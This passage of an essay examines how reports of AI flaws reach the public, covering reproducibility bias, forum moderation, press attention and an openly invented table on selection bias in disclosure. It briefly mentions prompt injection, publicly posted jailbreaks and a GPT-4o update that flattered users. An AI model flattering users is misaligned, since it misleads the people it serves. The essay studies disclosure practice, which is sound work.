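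These are a few anonymous opinions, many from people who had only read the article, but they are still useful evidence of what a public report has to overcome.

### Why some findings spread

People are more likely to believe a report of a flaw if they can reproduce it. News of prompt injection spread quickly in 2022 partly because anyone with access to GPT-3 could try it. Readers can't reproduce a rare data leak between two strangers' accounts, even though it may be far more harmful. Public attention therefore goes to flaws that are easy to reproduce, which tend to be jailbreaks and silly answers.

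Even a thread full of successful attempts can be misleading. If 200 readers try an attack that works 5% of the time, about ten will succeed. If the other 190 don't post, the attack will look thoroughly confirmed.

The author's name also matters. Readers who have no time to run a test can reasonably rely on it, because a well-known researcher has a reputation to lose, but this works badly for someone reporting a first flaw. Raji had a co-author at MIT and, eventually, the support of a Turing Award winner, but most students who test a commercial product have no such backing.

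Reporters look for a harm that their readers will understand at once, such as a chatbot insulting a customer. The log-viewer flaw takes a paragraph to explain, even to programmers. But press interest can get a report to people inside a company whom a web form doesn't reach, as happened when the Financial Times took up Bynario's blocked report to Apple.

### Getting past the moderators

Many flaws are first reported on social media because the people who find them don't know where else to send them. Longpre and colleagues write that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that this confusion contributes to a culture of posting many jailbreaks publicly, sometimes irresponsibly. People can post almost anything on a large social network, but most posts get little attention. Specialist forums are more selective, though they differ in how they select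 posts.

Moderators of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, review a newcomer's first contributions before they appear. Under a policy the forum adopted in 2025, people may use a language model to help them write, but they must add significant value of their own and vouch for everything in the result.

Hacker News relies more on its users, who vote posts up and flag those they think don't belong. Under its guidelines, users should keep an article's original title unless it is misleading, and should not use the site mainly for promotion. The guidelines also prohibit AI-written comments. Full Disclosure, a long-running mailing list for security researchers, is lightly moderated and has no voting. A report posted there may get little attention, but it leaves a dated public record.

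Forums have good reason to screen posts, since they would otherwise fill up with invented reports like those that swamped curl. But the rules are hardest on someone with a real finding, a new account and poor English who has asked a language model to write the report. Moderators may reject the post for its style before anyone looks at the evidence. That person would do better to write a few plain sentences themselves, even in imperfect English, and attach the logs.

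### When attention goes to the wrong place

A dispute over a flaw can easily get more attention than the flaw itself. Eurostar's chatbot made headlines largely because of the company's remark about blackmail, while critics thought most of the findings weren't vulnerabilities. People who read only the headlines could have learned about Eurostar's conduct in the dispute but almost nothing about the risk to its customers.

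Examples of the opposite mistake are harder to find, because a true report that everyone ignored leaves little trace. The Agent Builder comment may be such a report. It became visible only because someone else's article had attracted readers who cared about the same problem.

Public attention also helps only when the maker is able to fix the flaw. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could withdraw it within days because it still had the previous version. Prompt injection has had far more publicity than any single product's flaw, yet attackers can still use it.

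A company under pressure may fix only the example that everyone has seen. Raji and Buolamwini later acknowledged that their own audit could similarly lead companies to improve only on the groups and tasks it tested. Retesting with new examples is the best check, but by then the press has usually stopped covering the flaw.

### The cases nobody sees

Suppose that researchers send companies 1,000 valid reports. The table shows one invented outcome.

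| What happens | Number of reports | Does the public hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company accepts the report and quietly fixes the flaw | 900 | Rarely |
| The company rejects the report and the researcher gives up | 80 | No |
| The company rejects the report and the researcher publishes, but few people notice | 12 | Barely |
| The company rejects the report, the researcher publishes, and many people notice | 8 | Yes |

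If the companies then fix six of the last eight flaws, the public sees eight wrongful rejections and six reversals. It doesn't see that the companies in this example accepted 90% of the reports without any publicity, or that researchers abandoned ten times as many rejected reports as became well known. People could easily conclude, wrongly, that companies usually reject valid reports and that publicity usually works.

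The six reversals don't prove that attention helped, because we don't know what happened to the 12 flaws that few people noticed. If the companies also fixed nine of those, the success rate would be 75% in both groups, and attention would have made no difference. If they fixed none, attention would look decisive, but the eight flaws that drew it might have done so because they were more serious or easier to fix.

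Visible cases can also understate the effect of publicity. Vendors usually fix the flaws Google Project Zero reports before its disclosure deadline, so the team rarely has to publish an unpatched flaw. The threat of publication may have prompted those fixes, but they wouldn't be counted as public reversals.

For a fairer test, researchers who have already decided to publish a batch of findings could promote a random half to the press, post the rest quietly, and compare how long the repairs took. They would have to leave out any flaw so dangerous that users need the widest possible warning. Bounty platforms could help with less effort by publishing how many closed reports they later reopened, and how many of those had been made public before they were reopened.
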